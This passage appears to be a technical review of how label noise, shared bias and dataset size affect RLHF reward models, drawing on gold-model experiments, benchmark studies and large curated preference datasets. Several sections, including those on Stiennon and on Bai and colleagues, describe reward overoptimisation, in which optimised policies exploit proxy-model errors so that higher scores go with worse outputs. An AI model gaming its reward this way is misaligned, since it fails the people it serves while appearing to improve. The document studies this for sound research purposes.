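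The study also tested each of the six noise levels with datasets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. These results could be used to check whether noise only reduces the effective number of comparisons. If it does, multiplying M by the right factor for each noise level should make the curves coincide. Sun and colleagues did not try this, and the range of M may be too narrow for a clear answer. A gain strictly proportional to √(log M) would grow by only 12% from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The measurements were also all made at a single value of N, so they do not show whether noise moved the peak.

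### Effects on benchmark accuracy

Other studies measure how often a reward model ranks held-out pairs correctly, without optimising a policy against it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on human ratings of how much better one response is than another, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The model learned the rewards and the thresholds that separate one rating from the next. To add noise, they replaced a share of the ratings with random draws from the seven levels.

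If the original rating was not a tie, a random replacement reverses the preference at three of the seven levels, keeps its direction at three and makes it a tie at one. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses only about 11% of the preferences. The table gives average accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
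|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that performance with 25% of ratings replaced "matches the clean baseline" holds for RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by four points. Performance clearly declined on both benchmarks at higher replacement rates.

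The four-point fall may be partly due to chance. In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings up or down by one level with equal probability. RewardBench accuracy varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no trend, and was highest when every rating had moved, so differences of about four points can evidently arise between runs with similar data. The clean and noisy models may also have trained for different lengths of time. The noisy models trained for five passes, but the clean RewardBench result is identical to one from the main experiments, where models trained for eight.

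They call the one-level shifts "systematic" noise and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. But shifts in both directions average out, and a one-level shift can strengthen a preference, weaken it or turn it into a tie, but never reverse it. The test shows that the model tolerates imprecise ratings, but not how it would perform if the labellers all favoured the same wrong feature.

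Im and Li tested uniform label flips on methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. They used Llama-3.1-8B and three loss functions, including the logistic loss of direct preference optimisation, and averaged test accuracy over ten runs at each flip rate. The data were statements that a model with a given trait, such as a willingness to make acausal trades, would endorse or reject. How much the flips lowered accuracy depended on how the data were distributed, as their theory predicts.

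These results probably understate the effect of flipped labels on ordinary preference data. Statements about a single trait form two compact clusters, as the theory assumes, and telling these clusters apart is much easier than judging which of two good answers is better.

It is uncertain how much such losses of accuracy would reduce the gold reward. If benchmark pairs were random pairs in the Gaussian model, a fall in accuracy from 0.843 to 0.804 would reduce the gain by 7%, and a fall to 0.722 would reduce it by 27%. But real benchmarks do not consist of such pairs, and best-of-N depends on the ranking of the highest-scoring responses. Coste and colleagues found that validation loss was a poor guide to which of five proxies trained on the same clean labels was safe to optimise. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with a lower loss did, although the differences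 in loss were small.

### Training that excludes suspect labels

The loss correction of Chowdhury and colleagues relies on a single known flip rate. Pan and colleagues reject that assumption and try to identify which labels are wrong. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses a rating for each response instead of comparisons between pairs.

SelectiveRM matches rated responses in the data with the reward model's predictions for responses. A match is good if the two responses have similar embeddings and the rating is close to the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport, the mathematical framework for such matching, would require every rating to have a match, so the model would have to fit the wrong ones too. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction and leaves out the ratings that match worst, which are typically those that contradict the ratings of similar responses. In a small synthetic example, matching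 60% of the data excluded all the wrong ratings.

Pan and colleagues report that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones on several benchmarks. Its design makes two problems hard to avoid. A developer must choose the fraction to match without knowing how many ratings are wrong, and a correct rating of an unusual response may look like an error because similar responses received different ratings.

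### Testing a shared bias

Filtering by consistency would not catch a systematic error. If every labeller overrates long answers, similar responses receive similarly inflated ratings, so none looks inconsistent. Ensembles have the same weakness, because all their members learn the same bias. Sun and colleagues' classifiers would learn it too, since longer answers do win more often in such data.

None of these experiments injected this kind of error, although a gold model makes it easy to do so. Aouad and colleagues have gold scores for all the responses in their 300,000 pairs. They could add a length bonus to each score, relabel the pairs by the total, retrain the proxies and measure the original gold reward as before. They could then compare the results with those from a second set of labels that has the same share of errors, placed at random.

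In the earlier model of a length bonus, a bonus of 0.5 made 15% of the labels wrong and reduced the gain by 11%, even with unlimited data. Flipping 15% of labels at random would reduce the gain by only about 3% at 300,000 comparisons, assuming the inverse-square rule and a gain strictly proportional to √(log M), and that loss should shrink as M grows. The eight-point difference between the two losses would be hard to measure reliably with the original 128 test prompts, so the experiment would need more.

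Clustered errors are also untested, because label errors in all the gold-reward experiments were independent given the reward gap. In real data, one careless labeller may account for many wrong labels, or the errors may concentrate on a topic that few labellers understand. A proxy could then be accurate on most prompts and nearly useless on some, even at a moderate overall error rate.

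## Reward models trained on human preference data

Human preferences have no gold score, so researchers cannot plot gold-reward gain against the number of human comparisons, M, as they do with a gold model. Instead, they mainly measure how accurately a reward model predicts labels outside its training data. This accuracy usually rises slowly with M when the training and test labels come from the same source, but it can stop rising or even fall when the test labels come from other people. In the largest study of label quality, checking the labels improved reward models far more than adding unchecked pairs did.

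### Substitutes for a gold score

*Held-out accuracy* uses comparisons excluded from the training data. Benchmarks such as RewardBench use pairs from other sources, and many of these pairs have a correct answer. The most direct substitute for measuring the true reward is to show people responses from the optimised policy and the reference policy and ask which they prefer.

Collecting new human judgements soon becomes expensive. If people prefer one policy's responses to the reference policy's 70% of the time and another's 72% of the time, telling the two apart takes about 4,000 judgements of each. An experiment with ten dataset sizes and ten values of N would need 400,000 judgements for its 100 policies, more than the largest training set of Aouad and colleagues. Many studies therefore use a language model as the judge.

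Accuracy is much easier to measure than reward, but equal improvements in accuracy don't produce equal gains in reward. In the Gaussian theory of best-of-N, raising accuracy from 60% to 63% increases the gain by 29%, while raising it from 80% to 83% increases it by only 6%. Errors in the held-out labels also distort measured accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and each point of measured improvement corresponds to two points of real improvement. If the labellers share a bias towards long answers, a reward model's measured accuracy rises when it learns that bias.

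Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can diverge from the performance of policies trained with it. They used several reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning and averaged each policy's scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Policy from Llama-3.1-8B | Policy from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
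| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork v0.2, 27 billion | 94.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 27-billion-parameter model has a higher RewardBench score than the 4-billion-parameter one but produced worse policies from both starting points. With Llama, the older 8-billion-parameter model produced a worse policy than supervised fine-tuning alone, despite a RewardBench score of 93.1. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found weak or inverse correlations between RewardBench scores and downstream performance.

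### Early results with human labels

The first measurements came from a project on summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Trained on all the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

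Equal gains per doubling of M fit growth like log M. They are evidence against growth like √M, under which each doubling would add 41% more than the one before. They are not enough to distinguish log M from √(log M), because the two curves would differ by at most 0.04 percentage points over three doublings.

Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to judge the optimised summaries. As optimisation continued, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Overoptimisation therefore occurs with human judgements as well as with gold models, though this test does not show how the peak moves with M.

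Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked for overoptimisation without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They optimised policies against a "train" model from one half and scored them throughout training with "test" models from the other. If a policy exploits errors peculiar to the train model, its score on that model rises faster than its score on the test models.

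The test models can't reveal errors that both halves of the data share, which is why Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive. If the labellers in both halves gave length a bonus of 0.5, as in the earlier model with independent quality and length, one fifth of the improvement in the test model's score would come from extra length.

Adding data raised accuracy at different rates on later datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy most on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, by 2.4–4.7%. The largest models gained less than the smaller ones. Shen and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 2 report, in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples.

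On RewardBench, adding more training data from the same dataset often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a higher score than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues released, so relevance to the test mattered more than a fourteenfold difference in the number of preference comparisons.

### Fifteen million forum votes

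Human labels are too expensive to collect by the million, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they took two answers with different net votes and treated the higher-voted one as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over these pairs and tracked the pairwise logistic loss on three kinds of test.

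| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that contain errors or miss the question | Loss fell like a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Identify the correct answer in mathematics, coding and similar tasks | Loss fell on all tests for the largest model, on a few for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
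| Subjective | Predict the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

The subjective tests are the closest to what RLHF is meant to learn, but scores on them did not improve with scale. Noise in the test labels can't fully explain this, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 of the forum pairs agreed with chatbot users 62.8% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model, whose data sources include votes from such users, reached 77.3% on the same benchmark. The forum votes lacked some of the information needed to predict these users' preferences.

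Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test labellers want different things. As training continued, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while chatbot users and GPT-4 tended to favour longer, more heavily formatted answers. To test this, they fitted a correction for length and formatting on each test set. The correction made the 72-billion-parameter model look better than the 7-billion one in most cases, but the loss still did not fall with more data. It also hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, so style can't explain the plateau on their labels. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question.

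In their data, reward models also relied on length more than the votes justified at first, and training on more pairs reduced this excess. On held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82% very early in training. Where voters preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. But voters do favour longer answers to some extent, and more votes would not remove that part of the bias even if that preference were a mistake.

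One experiment by Wang and colleagues resembles the experiments with gold models. They drew 256 responses to each benchmark question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used reward models from different points in training to select the best, and had a language model judge the selections. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, AlpacaEval results peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while Arena-Hard results kept improving until 10 million. The policy, the number of samples and the reward models were the same, so the difference must come from the questions and the judge. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the judge's instructions, which include a request for concise answers on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval.

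A curve in M therefore depends on whose judgement defines the reward, a problem that experiments with a gold model avoid.

Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on other preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, with and without first training them on the votes. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on the votes and then on 100,000 comparisons scored 72.1, almost the same as the 72.4 for the model trained on 800,000 comparisons without the votes. On AlpacaEval, the first model scored well below the second, 46.4 against 53.2. The number of purpose-made comparisons a developer needs thus depends on what the model has already learned.

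### Forty million pairs, checked and unchecked

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contain prompts or responses written by language models. They then checked the labels, removed or corrected doubtful ones, and trained their main models on the 26 million pairs that passed.

Curation had two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled similar pairs, with the human-verified pairs included in the prompt as examples. A reward model trained on the results was tested against the human labels, and its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without further human labels.

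The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage, in tests with an early version of the data.

| Training data | At the start | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

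Filtering removes pairs, so the better results came from a smaller M. Reversing the labels on the rejected pairs and putting them back added another four points, which suggests many of those labels were wrong. In the second stage, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the model trained on the starting set.

Pooling datasets did not help either. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and another on all of them combined. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4, and the combination gave 68.9. The choice of test also matters when comparing datasets. Of two datasets of votes by chatbot users, the one with 100,000 votes gave higher accuracy on such users' preferences than the one with 55,000 (69.4% against 67.1%), but a lower average over seven benchmarks (61.7 against 62.5).

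Curation may help partly because it makes the data resemble the benchmarks. The annotators gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and discarded those where they could not pick a winner. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. But the improvement was not confined to public benchmarks. In a test on unpublished human labels, their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o.

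Humans made roughly 100,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The results show that these labels were much more useful than their number suggests, because they guided the labelling of millions of other pairs. The results do not show what ten times as many human labels would add.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws for how reward models scale with model size and computation. The pretraining pairs are synthetic and labelled by whether both responses came from the same language model, so the laws do not describe the effect of adding more human comparisons.

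### How often people agree

Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed with the recorded preferences 76% of the time for summaries, and annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time for responses to general instructions. Liu and colleagues had people relabel their verified pairs without help from language models. The new labels matched the verified ones for 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Labels from language models alone matched for 75% and 63%, respectively.

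Labellers agree less often on pairs of responses that a reward model scores similarly. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to label 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each, and sorted the pairs by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest differences. In the fifth with the smallest, it agreed less than half the time, which is consistent with chance for a group of about 100 pairs. Bradley–Terry noise would produce this pattern, but uniform label flips would not by themselves.

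Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

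The two high figures are probably not rates of wrong comparisons. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate sample labelled "chosen" or "rejected". A good response can lose to a better one, and a classifier that scores one response at a time may then disagree with its label. Even if every comparison were correct, a response at the 70th percentile of quality would lose 30% of its comparisons with random responses. Averaged over all percentiles, a perfect classifier would disagree with a quarter of the labels. The first three datasets include ratings of single responses, which avoid this problem and may account for their much lower figures.

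An experiment by Shen and colleagues gives a weaker hint that HH-RLHF is noisy. When they flipped labels at random, the preference probabilities of reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on chatbot users' votes moved more quickly towards 50% than those from the other two datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier before any were flipped. They also call all four datasets robust, because reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy with 30% of labels flipped. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because random guessing is right 50% of the time, which is already 71% of an accuracy of 70%.

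### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

If two annotators each make independent random errors at rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). An agreement rate of 73% would then mean that each is wrong 16% of the time. But the same rate can arise in other ways, which affect a reward model differently.

| What causes the disagreement | Agreement | Labels that are wrong | Effect of more comparisons |
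|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors by each annotator | 73% | 16% | The errors average out |
| The same random errors, plus a shared length bias that misjudges 15% of pairs | 73% | 26% | Only the random errors average out |
| No errors, but 16% of annotators hold the opposite values | 73% | No single answer | The reward model learns the majority's values more precisely |

A shared bias does not lower the agreement rate, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other. The rate therefore cannot be used to detect this kind of error, which does the most lasting harm.

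When annotators' values differ, there is no longer a single gold reward. If each pair has one anonymous label, the data in the third row look identical to those in the first, and a reward model learns the majority's preferences in both cases. In the third row, however, every gain for the majority is an equal loss for the minority, so the average gain over all annotators is only 68% of the majority's. Real disagreements are rarely so complete, but treating them as random label flips hides the minority's losses.

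Conflicting preferences may also affect training differently from random errors. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. They did not study this further.

Developers could separate some of these causes by recording who gave each label. Random error shows up when the same person gives different answers to the same pair, and differing values show up as stable differences between people. Repeating labels is not enough alone to detect a shared bias, which would need an outside check, such as review by experts with more time or a test of whether an answer works. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times for more than a third of the pairs, although its agreement with people across that fifth was no better than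 chance.

### What human data can say about a law in M

The human evidence is compatible with slow growth. Accuracy on summaries rose by a constant amount each time the number of comparisons, M, doubled. This fits a law in log M or, over so short a range, √(log M). These studies don't test the √(log M) law directly, because they measured accuracy and the law concerns the best gain from optimisation. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off even if the achievable reward does not.

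The plateaus in larger datasets are also not evidence of a ceiling on gold reward. The theory assumes that all M comparisons follow the same gold reward, and the datasets in *WorldPM* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* don't meet that assumption. In *WorldPM*, the training and test labels came from different people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding unchecked pairs from many sources helped little, but adding checked pairs from the same sources kept helping.

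A closer test could use Bai and colleagues' method. With HH-RLHF, for example, an experimenter could train a judge on 80,000 comparisons, train proxies on subsets of the other 80,000, and record each proxy's peak gain according to the judge. The judge would be imperfect and would score any bias the labellers share as a gain. The experimenter could collect fresh human judgements at the smallest and largest M to check whether people also see an improvement. That would take about 4,000 judgements for each policy, far fewer in total than measuring the whole curve with people would require.
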